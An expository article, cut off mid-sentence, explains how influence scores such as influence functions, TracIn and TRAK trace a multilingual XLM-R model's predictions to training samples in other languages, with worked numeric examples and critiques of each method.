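# Tracing a Fine-Tuned Multilingual Model's Predictions to Training Samples in Other Languages

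## Multilingual fine-tuning and the question of which training samples mattered

Training data attribution estimates how much each training sample contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. Researchers have applied it to language models that learn one task from several languages at once, to find out whether the answer to a Spanish question depends only on Spanish training samples or also on French, German or Korean ones. An attribution method assigns an influence score to each pair of training and test samples. A positive score means that, by the method's estimate, the training sample reduced the model's error on the test sample.

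Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, trained a model to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, using 2,000 sentence pairs in each of five languages. In one example, they tested it on a Spanish pair about two Romanian rivers. One sentence says the Tabaci flows into the Leurda, and the other says the reverse in nearly the same words. Of the 10,000 training pairs, the one with the highest influence score (4.19) is a Spanish pair that reverses the rivers Borcut and Colnici in the same way. The second (4.15) contains the same two sentences in the opposite order, and the third (4.10) is a French pair about the Slatina and the Cochirleanca.

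The two Spanish pairs and the one French pair have similar scores, so the French pair seems to have mattered about as much as the best Spanish one. The scores alone don't establish that the model learned something about swapped rivers from French and used it in Spanish. Nor can we conclude that a third of the answer came from French just because one of the three pairs is French.

None of that follows yet. The French pair has the same label as the test pair, nearly the same sentence pattern, and words that look alike in the two languages (*afluente*, *affluent*). Any of these could have put it near the top. Every training pair existed in all five languages, so the model was also trained on the Borcut pair in French, but that translation did not make the top three. The score of 4.10 is also an estimate, and no one can judge how good it is without first saying what it estimates.

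### How a multilingual classifier learns

The model in the river example is XLM-R, which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). It is a transformer, a neural network that splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each vector takes in information from the others. XLM-R uses one vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and one set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, for every language. The input has no label identifying its language. The base version, which Choenni and colleagues used, has 12 layers and 270 million parameters.

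Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, XLM-R learned to fill in hidden tokens in web text from 100 languages, without translations to align the languages. In fine-tuning, a researcher trains the network further on labelled samples of one task. Choenni and colleagues added a classification head, a small extra network that reads the vector at the start of the input and outputs a probability for each label. They then updated the head and transformer together on 10,000 samples, the only ones their influence scores cover. Anything Spanish and French share from pretraining is already in the parameters before fine-tuning begins, and Choenni and colleagues concede that the two stages are hard to disentangle.

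Fine-tuning works by reducing a loss, a number that says how wrong the model is on a sample. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a confident right answer has a loss near zero. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry for each parameter, and each entry says how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. In its simplest form, one training step on a sample $z$ is

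$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \eta_t \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^{t})$$

where $\theta^{t}$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The parameters move a little way against the gradient, and the loss on $z$ falls.

Since all languages share $\theta$, a step on a French sample also changes the loss on Spanish ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the French step lowers the Spanish loss when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and raises it when they point in opposite directions. Gradient-based attribution builds on this. Because the gradients change during training, some methods also need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at particular moments. Choenni and colleagues kept one for each epoch, or full pass through the training data.

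The helpful case makes zero-shot transfer possible, so a model fine-tuned on a task only in English can often do the same task in Korean. In the harmful case, called negative interference, parameter updates that help with one language hurt another. Sharing a network also has a drawback in pretraining. When Conneau and colleagues went from 7 pretraining languages to 100 without enlarging the network, average accuracy on a standard inference test fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. They attributed the drop to the languages sharing a fixed capacity.

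### The three datasets

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled text. Two are parallel, which means that every sample is translated into each language.

Each XNLI sample pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave." In *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) collected 7,500 English pairs for development and testing and hired translators to put them into 14 other languages. They machine-translated the much larger training set. They translated the pairs rather than writing new ones in each language partly to keep the data as similar as possible across languages. Translation mostly preserved the labels. Bilingual annotators recovered the agreed English label for 85% of a sample of English pairs and 83% of a sample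 of French ones.

The river sentences come from PAWS-X, which is based on the English dataset PAWS. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* from sentence pairs that have almost the same words but often different meanings, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. They made the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences out of English and back, and human raters then judged each pair. Models trained on earlier paraphrase data scored below 40% on these pairs. *PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the Wikipedia part to six more languages, using human translators for the test pairs and a machine translation service for the 49,401 training pairs. The top of the river list looks so uniform because the dataset is full of near-identical sentences with two names exchanged.

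*The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (MARC; Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) contains product reviews that customers wrote in six languages, with no translations. Each language has 200,000 training reviews, with equal numbers at each star rating. The mix of products varies a good deal between languages, and the Chinese reviews are disproportionately about books.

For each task, Choenni and colleagues reduced the labels to two and fine-tuned on 2,000 samples in each of five languages.

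| Dataset | The choice the model makes | Fine-tuning languages | Parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | entailment or not | English, French, German, Russian, Spanish | yes |
| PAWS-X | paraphrase or not | English, French, German, Korean, Spanish | yes |
| MARC | negative (1–2 stars) or positive (4–5 stars) | Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish | no |

Parallel data helps separate the influence of a training sample's language from the influence of its content. Suppose the test sample is a Spanish review of a novel and the highest-scoring training samples are Chinese. In MARC, which is not parallel, that might reflect how the model handles Chinese and Spanish, or only that the Chinese portion has more book reviews. PAWS-X rules out the second explanation. If its Spanish portion has forty pairs about rivers, its Korean portion has the same forty with the same labels, so each language starts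 with the same chance of supplying an influential sample.

The chance is equal only in content, because the English training samples are originals and the rest are machine translations. The translations are probably closer to English, and to one another, than text by native writers would be. Choenni and colleagues note that translation may reduce the variation between languages and so inflate the apparent sharing, which is why they included MARC.

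### Leaving one sample out

What should an influence score estimate? The standard answer is a counterfactual. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point". Take the sample out, train again from the same start, and see what happens to the loss on the test sample. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, write this leave-one-out influence as

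$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LOO}}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}};\, \theta_{\mathcal{D} \setminus z_i}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}};\, \theta_{\mathcal{D}})$$

Here $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ are the final parameters after training on the whole set $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta_{\mathcal{D} \setminus z_i}$ are those after training on everything except sample $z_i$. Suppose the full model gives the right answer on the Tabaci pair a probability of 0.90, and a model trained without the French Slatina pair gives it 0.88. The losses are 0.105 and 0.128, so the influence of the French pair is about 0.02. It is positive because removing the pair raised the loss.

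Computing this number for every training sample requires one model trained on all the samples and another for each sample left out. With 10,000 samples, that makes 10,001 training runs. At ten minutes per run, an assumed but plausible figure, the job would take 69 days on one machine. The models could then be reused for any number of test samples if they were all stored, but 10,001 copies of XLM-R base take up nearly 11 terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

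Even that number is too low, because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data, shuffled differently, can differ on a given test sample by more than the effect of removing one pair. Repeating every run and averaging the results reduces this noise, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note that halving the error of the estimate takes about four times as many models. Repeating each run ten times would mean 100,010 trainings.

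Leave-one-out influence also has a defect that more computation can't fix. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, point out that when a training set contains copies or near copies, deleting one of them is likely to change nothing, even if together they matter a great deal. The two Spanish samples at the top of the river list are the same sentences in reverse order. If one is removed, the model still learns the same thing from the other. Parallel data makes the problem worse, since each pair has four translations in the same training set, and any of them may teach the model the same thing. A leave-one-out influence near zero can therefore mean that a sample taught the model nothing, or that it taught something the model would have learned anyway.

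Garima and colleagues proposed TracIn, the attribution method behind the river scores, partly for this reason. It scores a sample by what its gradients did during one actual training run, whether or not another sample could have replaced it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two problems. One is to work out what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, and the other is to work out what each sample contributed to the particular model that the actual run produced. They say researchers commonly conflate the two. Choenni and colleagues come close to doing so, since they define influence as the effect of leaving a sample out and then compute it with TracIn.

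### Shared representations, transfer and attribution

People who say that a multilingual model "shares" between languages may mean that its internal representations are similar across languages, that training on one language improves results in another, or that specific samples in one language influenced a prediction in another. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

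Similar representations across languages are weak evidence that training data in one language influenced predictions in another. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared language models that had each learned a single language, with separate parameters and separate text. They fed translated sentences to pairs of models and measured how similar the two sets of internal vectors were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average over 36 language pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentence pairings. They could also transfer facts from the English model into the German one with a simple rotation. The German model had trained on no English apart from stray traces in its corpus, so the similarity cannot be a sign of cross-language influence. It presumably arises because people talk about similar things in every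 language. Alignment that requires a rotation is a weaker kind of sharing than using the same parameters, but measuring similarity alone cannot show how much of it joint training produced.

Researchers measure transfer by test results. Yang and colleagues measured it on PAWS-X with multilingual BERT, an older model of the same general kind as XLM-R. The model reached 71.7% on Korean when fine-tuned on English only, 79.9% when fine-tuned on Korean only, using the machine-translated training set, and 83.9% when fine-tuned on all seven languages together. Adding the other six languages therefore raised the Korean score by four points, even though they contained only versions of the same sentence pairs, while English gained 0.3 points. *ATLAS* (2025), a far larger study, presents scaling laws that predict a model's performance from the make-up of its training data and include a term for what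 other languages contribute.

Making a model's representations of translations more similar does not always improve transfer between languages. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R base to bring translations closer together, fine-tuned it on English, and tested it on nine other languages. With training that aligned whole sentences, accuracy at sorting sentences by topic rose by 10 to 15 points if they froze the network and fine-tuned only the last layer. If they fine-tuned the whole network, as Choenni and colleagues do, accuracy changed by at most one point in either direction, though the fully fine-tuned model also started from a higher baseline (88% against 72%). The gradients for bringing translations together and the gradients for the task were often close to perpendicular, so progress on one did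 little for the other.

Attribution addresses the remaining claim, about single samples and single predictions, and its results can differ from the test results. The 2,000 French samples might raise Spanish accuracy on average even though the Slatina pair made the model less confident about the Tabaci. Or the Slatina pair might have pushed the model towards the right answer, even though training on the Spanish samples alone would have worked just as well.

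## How an influence score is computed

Directly measuring the effect of removing a sample from the training set takes thousands of training runs. Influence functions instead use calculus to work out how the trained parameters would change if the sample stayed in and counted slightly more. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and sometimes with as few as 24 data points. Koh and Liang later applied it to neural networks.

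### Upweighting one sample

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n$ training samples, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it. Now give sample $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta)$ instead, and call the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

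If $\epsilon$ is small, the new minimum should lie close to the old one. We can then approximate the gradient at the new point by its value at the old point plus its rate of change times the distance moved. That rate of change is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Leaving out terms that are tiny when $\epsilon$ is tiny gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \hat\theta) + H\,(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) \approx 0$$

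The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum. Solving for the movement of the parameters:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

To get the effect on a test sample, multiply this movement by the test sample's gradient. The test loss changes by about $-\epsilon\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \hat\theta)$. It falls when the product of test gradient, inverse Hessian and training gradient is positive, so that product can serve as the influence score:

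$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{IF}}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

Each sample starts with weight $1/n$, so deleting one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, which raises the test loss by about $\mathcal{I}_{\text{IF}}/n$. With 10,000 training samples, deleting a sample with a score of 200 would raise the test loss by about 0.02.

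The sign of an influence score causes much confusion in this literature. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign, which gives helpful samples negative scores. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, reversed the sign so that a positive score means the sample lowers the test loss, and *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) did the same for language tasks. Choenni and colleagues copy the minus sign when they introduce influence functions, but they define influence as the increase in loss from leaving a sample out, which would need a plus sign. This doesn't affect their results, because they rank samples with TracIn, where a positive score means the sample is helpful.

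The inverse Hessian adjusts for how steeply the total loss curves in the direction a training sample pushes the parameters. If it curves steeply, even a small move sharply raises the loss on the other samples, which limits how far the parameters shift. The same push moves them much further if the loss is nearly flat. For example, a push against a curvature of 4 moves the parameters a quarter as far as a push against a curvature of 1.

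Nobody can write this matrix down for a model like XLM-R base. With 270 million parameters it has about $7 \times 10^{16}$ entries, or some 290 petabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang get round this by never forming it. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector about as cheaply as it computes a gradient, and repeated multiplications are enough to approximate $H^{-1}\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}})$. One of their two procedures starts from the test gradient $v$ and repeats

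$$x_{j} = v + (I - H_j)\,x_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training sample, and the loss is scaled so that the sum settles down. They do this once per test sample and multiply the result by each training gradient. *FastIF* (2020) speeds the calculation up by tuning the settings of the recursion, running it in parallel, and first narrowing the training set to the nearest neighbours of the test sample. Choenni and colleagues chose not to narrow the training set this way. Preselecting neighbours favours samples whose internal vectors already look alike, and they wanted a view of sharing that didn't depend on those vectors.

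### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation assumes that the model is at a unique minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) states this requirement as a strictly convex loss with a positive-definite Hessian. The change must also be small. A fine-tuned transformer meets this last condition for single samples but fails the others.

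Choenni and colleagues stop training when results on held-out data stop improving, after four or five passes through the data. The gradient of the training loss at that point is small at best, so the term above that would vanish at a minimum is still present.

Curvature is a worse problem. When a network has 270 million parameters and 10,000 training samples, its parameters can change in many ways without changing its answers on any of the samples. Most approximations keep only the part of the Hessian that comes from how the outputs depend on the parameters (the Gauss–Newton part). For a two-label task, each sample can add curvature to that part in at most one direction, so at least 269,990,000 directions are flat and the matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every entry on the matrix's diagonal and so penalizes moving the parameters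 away from their present values. Damping makes the matrix invertible, but the choice of $\lambda$ can change which training sample ranks first.

Koh and Liang tested whether the scores remain accurate under these conditions. They took a small image classifier that had not converged, set $\lambda$ to 0.01, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes after deleting samples. The correlation was 0.86. This is encouraging, but the network had 2,616 parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as XLM-R base, and after each deletion they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

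Removing one sample in 10,000 is a small change, but the 2,000 French samples are a fifth of the data, so adding up their scores may not give the effect of training without French. Koh and Liang left the effect of whole subgroups as an open question.

### TracIn: following the training steps

Garima and colleagues' method needs neither a loss minimum nor the Hessian because it follows the training run itself. The ideal TracIn score of a training sample $z_i$ is the total reduction in test loss over the steps that used $z_i$, with increases counted as negative. If training uses one sample at a time, the scores of all the training samples add up exactly to the total reduction in test loss over the whole run, a property that leave-one-out influence lacks.

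Computing this exactly would mean measuring every test loss before and after every step, so Garima and colleagues approximate it. For a small step, the change in the test loss is roughly the test gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^{t+1}) \approx \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^{t}) + \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^{t}) \cdot (\theta^{t+1} - \theta^{t})$$

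Under plain gradient descent the parameters change by $-\eta_t \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta^{t})$. Substitute that in, and the reduction in test loss is about

$$\eta_t\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^{t}) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta^{t})$$

If the two gradients have a dot product of 7 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step should lower the test loss by about 0.07. The error in this estimate shrinks with the square of the learning rate. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at every step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

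In practice training handles samples in batches, and then each sample in a batch of $b$ gets $1/b$ of the credit. Nor does anyone keep the parameters from every step. The working version of TracIn uses $E$ saved checkpoints:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{TracIn}}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{e=1}^{E} \eta_e\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta_e) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_e)$$

This treats training as if it had visited each sample once between checkpoints, at the parameters of the checkpoint that follows. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. With one checkpoint per epoch, the model has already seen all 10,000 samples by the first checkpoint, so the formula includes no gradients from when the classification head had not yet learned anything about the task. Garima and colleagues recommend taking more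 checkpoints where the loss falls fastest, though not from the very start, when it fluctuates. In a test on photographs with deliberately wrong labels, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned those classes at different times.

Choenni and colleagues compute their language results with a version of this formula that, as printed, omits the learning rate. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (Choenni, Shutova and Garrette, 2023), a follow-up on the same three tasks, also omits it. If the rate stayed constant through fine-tuning, leaving it out multiplies every score by the same number and doesn't change the ranking. However, the scores no longer estimate a loss reduction. At the rate used for PAWS-X, 0.000009, a dot product of 7 corresponds to a loss reduction of about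 0.00006.

If the learning rate fell during training, as it often does, leaving it out of the score gives late epochs too much weight. Suppose one sample contributes 0.8 in the first epoch and 0.2 in the second, while another contributes 0.3 and 0.8. Without weights, the second sample ranks higher, 1.1 to 1.0. If the learning rate had halved between the epochs, weighting by it would rank the first higher, 0.9 to 0.7. Garima and colleagues got similar results when they weighted all checkpoints equally to look for mislabeled samples, so leaving out the learning rate may do little harm. But finding a mislabeled sample is easier than deciding whether a French sample outranks its Spanish translation.

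The larger departure is the optimiser, because both multilingual studies train with AdamW, which doesn't step along the gradient of the current batch. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and moves the parameter by the first divided by the square root of the second. It also shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, whatever the data. Because of the averaging, a step taken on a French sample still partly follows the gradients of the Spanish and Korean samples before it. Because of the division, a parameter whose gradients are usually large moves no further than one whose gradients are usually small, so a dot product that treats all parameters alike exaggerates the role of parameters with large gradients.

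Hammoudeh and Lowd call the ideal TracIn setting, with single-sample batches and no momentum, unrealistic. Garima and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation should change with the optimiser, but they expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form. *LESS* (2024) reports that language models trained to follow instructions perform significantly worse with plain gradient descent, so switching to it just to suit the formula is unattractive.

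### Long gradients and cosine similarity

A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, and gradients vary widely in length. For a classifier, the gradient on a sample is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This factor is 0.01 for a sample whose correct label gets a probability of 0.99, and 0.90 for one whose correct label gets only 0.10. Other things being equal, the second gradient is 90 times as long, and its dot product with any test gradient is 90 times as large.

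The same few badly fitted samples can rank as the most influential for many different predictions. Barshan and colleagues used ordinary influence functions to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places in these lists, and on average the model gave those images' own labels a probability of 0.51. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes the same weakness in TracIn, whose dot products overestimate the influence of outliers. Garima and colleagues themselves removed misclassified training samples from their lists before looking for patterns.

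Choenni and colleagues deal with it by replacing the dot product with cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of both gradients. What remains is the angle: 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposed. The score is then

$$\mathcal{I}_{\cos}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{e=1}^{E} \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta_e) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_e)}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta_e)\rVert\, \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_e)\rVert}$$

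Each term lies between −1 and 1, so a sum over $E$ checkpoints lies between $-E$ and $E$. Training on PAWS-X converged at epoch 5. If the sum runs over those five epochs, the top river score of 4.19 is an average cosine of 0.84, and the French pair's 4.10 is an average of 0.82. Training on XNLI converged at epoch 4, so the maximum score there is 4, and a score of 2.40 is an average of 0.60. Raw scores from the two tasks are therefore not on the same scale.

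A made-up model with two parameters shows how much an influence score depends on the choice of formula. The test gradient is (3, 1), and there is one training sample in each of three languages. The last two columns use an inverse Hessian with 0.25 and 1 on the diagonal, which means the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second.

| Training sample | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | With inverse Hessian | With inverse Hessian, normalised |
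|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | (2, 1) | 7 | **0.99** | 2.5 | **0.71** |
| French | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.71 | **2.75** | 0.43 |
| Korean | (6, −8) | **10** | 0.32 | −3.5 | −0.14 |

The dot product ranks the Korean sample first, with a score of $3 \times 6 + 1 \times (-8) = 10$, because its gradient is more than four times as long as the others. Cosine similarity ranks the Spanish sample first because (2, 1) points in almost the same direction as (3, 1). Using the inverse Hessian ranks the French sample first, because it discounts movement along the high-curvature first parameter and most of the French gradient lies along the second. It also gives the Korean sample a negative score, $3 \times 0.25 \times 6 - 8 = -3.5$, which means the sample counts as harmful.

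These rankings can all be correct because they measure different things. The dot product estimates which sample's step lowered the test loss most under plain gradient descent. The inverse Hessian score estimates which sample would matter most if we reweighted it and trained to a new minimum. Cosine measures which sample's gradient is closest in direction to the test gradient, regardless of its length. A French gradient of (0.001, 0.002) would therefore also have a cosine of 0.71, even though training on that sample would barely move the model.

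The last column gives the score Barshan and colleagues proposed, up to a constant shared by all three samples. They divide the influence score by the length of $H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i)$, the distance the parameters would move. This amounts to a cosine between the test gradient and that movement. Choenni and colleagues credit them for the normalisation but apply it to raw gradients. In this example, the Spanish sample scores highest under both versions, but the Korean sample is mildly helpful under one and harmful under the other.

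Damping, which adds $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal entries (4 and 1 here), can also reorder the list. French stays first when $\lambda$ is below 0.5, Spanish leads between 0.5 and 8, and Korean leads above 8, where damping outweighs the curvature and the ranking returns to that of the plain dot product. AdamW's rescaling can change the order too. If recent gradients had been four times as large for the first parameter as for the second, AdamW would shrink movement along the first by a factor of four relative to the second, which would put French first again.

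In ordinary TracIn, checkpoints from late in training contribute little to the score because their gradients are tiny. Cosine similarity normalises the gradients, which gives these checkpoints full weight, along with any noise that determines the direction of a tiny gradient.

A pattern like the Korean row appeared in real data. Choenni and colleagues report in a footnote that when they first tried FastIF without normalisation, "outlier fine-tuning languages (e.g. Korean) would suspiciously often be ranked on top." Korean is the language in PAWS-X least like the others, and long gradients are a plausible reason for its high ranking. However, the footnote gives no counts, and FastIF also differs from TracIn in using an inverse Hessian and only the final model, so we can't attribute the whole difference to normalisation.

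The Korean ranking may reflect a real effect, although Choenni and colleagues treat it as an artefact and a Spanish prediction that seems to rest on Korean samples does look odd. If Korean gradients were longer, Korean samples moved the parameters more, and under plain gradient descent they had a larger effect on every language, whether helpful or harmful. AdamW would have evened out some of that difference. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so the normalised scores can't be used to check whether Korean had an outsized effect. That requires a test independent of the scores, such as retraining.

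### Random projection

TracIn needs a gradient for every training sample at every checkpoint. For XLM-R base, storing 10,000 gradients takes nearly 11 terabytes, as much as storing the leave-one-out models would, and storing them for five checkpoints takes 54 terabytes. In their first study, Choenni and colleagues recomputed the scores against all 10,000 training samples for each test sample and checkpoint, and used only 125 test samples because of the computation this required.

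For the follow-up, they used random projection, which Garima and colleagues had suggested. They multiplied each gradient by a matrix $G$ of random numbers, with 256 rows and one column per parameter, to get a sketch of 256 numbers. All 10,000 sketches for one checkpoint fit in about 10 megabytes, roughly a millionth of the space the full gradients would take. Once the sketches are stored, scoring a new test sample requires computing only that sample's gradients, which made it practical to use 500 test samples per language.

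It's surprising that this works at all. Each entry of a sketch is a random mixture of the whole gradient, and two gradients that point the same way produce similar mixtures. If the random numbers have mean zero and variance $1/256$, the dot product of two sketches equals the dot product of the full gradients on average. Any single estimate will be off. For two gradients with a true cosine of $c$, the cosine of their sketches has a standard error of about

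$$\frac{1 - c^2}{\sqrt{256}}$$

That is 0.06 for unrelated gradients and 0.02 for a pair with a cosine of 0.82, like the French river pair. An error of 0.06 won't lift an unrelated sample past one with a cosine of 0.8. Close rankings are another matter. Over five checkpoints the errors add up to somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on how far they cancel. The French river pair trailed the best Spanish pair by 0.09. The original study computed those scores from full gradients, but with sketches the two could easily have changed places. (Near-identical samples have similar errors, which helps somewhat.)

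For the fully connected layers, the follow-up uses a variant that needs less computation. It projects the layer's input and its output gradient down to 16 numbers each, then multiplies every pair to get 256 numbers. Each factor depends on only 16 random directions, so the error is larger than the formula gives. Such errors should matter less for totals over hundreds of test samples than for one list, and the follow-up's language breakdown for the full model was similar to the original's.

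### Methods that put curvature or the optimiser back

TracIn with cosine similarity is one of the simpler options. Most newer methods try to account for something it omits, usually the Hessian, while keeping the computation feasible for large models.

TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replaces the network with a much simpler model that behaves like it near the trained parameters. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters, which turns the classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. It then shrinks those gradients by random projection. For logistic regression, statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one sample, and TRAK applies a simplified version:

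$$\tau(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(z_i)\,(1 - p_i)$$

Here $\phi$ is a sample's projected gradient, $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of all the training samples, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of $z_i$. The matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert. Finally, TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

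Park and colleagues train on subsets partly to cope with duplicated samples, because the effect of one copy becomes visible when the other is missing. This helps less with parallel data that has five versions of each sample. If the subsets were random halves, a subset containing a given sample would exclude all four of its translations only about one time in sixteen.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each step adds. Treating the network as linear can produce an error as large as the influence itself, and projection can add more, but the leave-one-out formula adds very little. TRAK's exact ranking can therefore differ a lot from the true one, though it still separates samples with a large influence from those with hardly any, unless the projection is too small. In a simulation with 200 parameters, they compared weak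 scores among related samples with strong scores among unrelated ones. The related scores were 1.66 times as large for true influence and 1.42 times as large when TRAK kept 150 dimensions, but only 0.42 times as large when it kept 20. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training samples, so they don't directly apply to XLM-R base, which has 27,000 parameters per sample. The results are still a reason for caution when comparing languages, because translations of the same sentence are likely to have similar influence, and TRAK is least reliable at ranking samples whose influence is similar.

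EK-FAC approximates the Hessian itself. It ignores interactions between layers, and within each layer it builds the curvature from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the size of the larger layers in XLM-R base, has 2.4 million weights. Its full Hessian block would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 10 million in total. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that the error from this factorisation remains however much data one uses to fit it. EK-FAC also handles only linear and convolutional layers, so the score omits influence that passes through other parts of the network.

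*DataInf* (2023) and *HyperINF* (2024) suit models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a pair of small matrices alongside its layers, so the gradients are far shorter. DataInf builds the curvature from the gradients of individual samples. It inverts each sample's damped matrix and averages the results, instead of inverting the average of the matrices. Each inverse has a simple closed form, which makes the method very fast, but the two orders of operation give different results. The average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, with an inverse of 0.4, whereas the average of their inverses is 0.625. HyperINF averages first and then inverts. It replaces the Hessian with a compact matrix of gradient products (generalised Fisher information) and inverts it with Schulz's method, which improves a guess $X$ for the inverse of $A$ by repeatedly computing $X(2I - AX)$. For the number 4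 and a first guess of 0.1, the successive values are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, approaching the true inverse of 0.25. HyperINF beat the other methods in its own tests on mislabelled data and data selection. DataInf acknowledges that the field has few good measures of success. One of its own tests assumes that samples from the same class should have more influence on each other, which favours any method sensitive to shared labels.

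LESS addresses AdamW instead of the Hessian. Its purpose is practical: choose the 5% of a large instruction-training set that will help most with a given task. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) lays out the procedure. LESS first trains a model with LoRA on a random part of the data, saving a checkpoint after each epoch. For the target samples it computes ordinary gradients. For the training samples it computes the step that Adam would take, using the running averages stored with the checkpoint. It projects both to a lower dimension and compares them, as *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) writes it, by

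$$\sum_{t} \bar\eta_t \cos\!\big(\tilde\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t),\; \tilde\Gamma(z_i, \theta_t)\big)$$

where $\tilde\Gamma$ is the projected Adam step and $\bar\eta_t$ the average learning rate around checkpoint $t$. This is close to the formula in the multilingual studies, with both of their omissions repaired. It keeps the cosine, so it still ignores how large a step each sample produces. It also scores samples that the warm-up model may never have trained on. For those, the score estimates what a step would do, which is what a data selector wants to know but not an account of how an existing model came to its answer.

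Bayesian influence functions, which Kreer and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, do without both the Hessian and direct comparisons of gradients. Imagine nudging the trained parameters at random many times, never far from where they started, and writing down the losses on a training sample and a test sample each time. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the samples depend on the same features of the model. The score is the covariance of the two losses:

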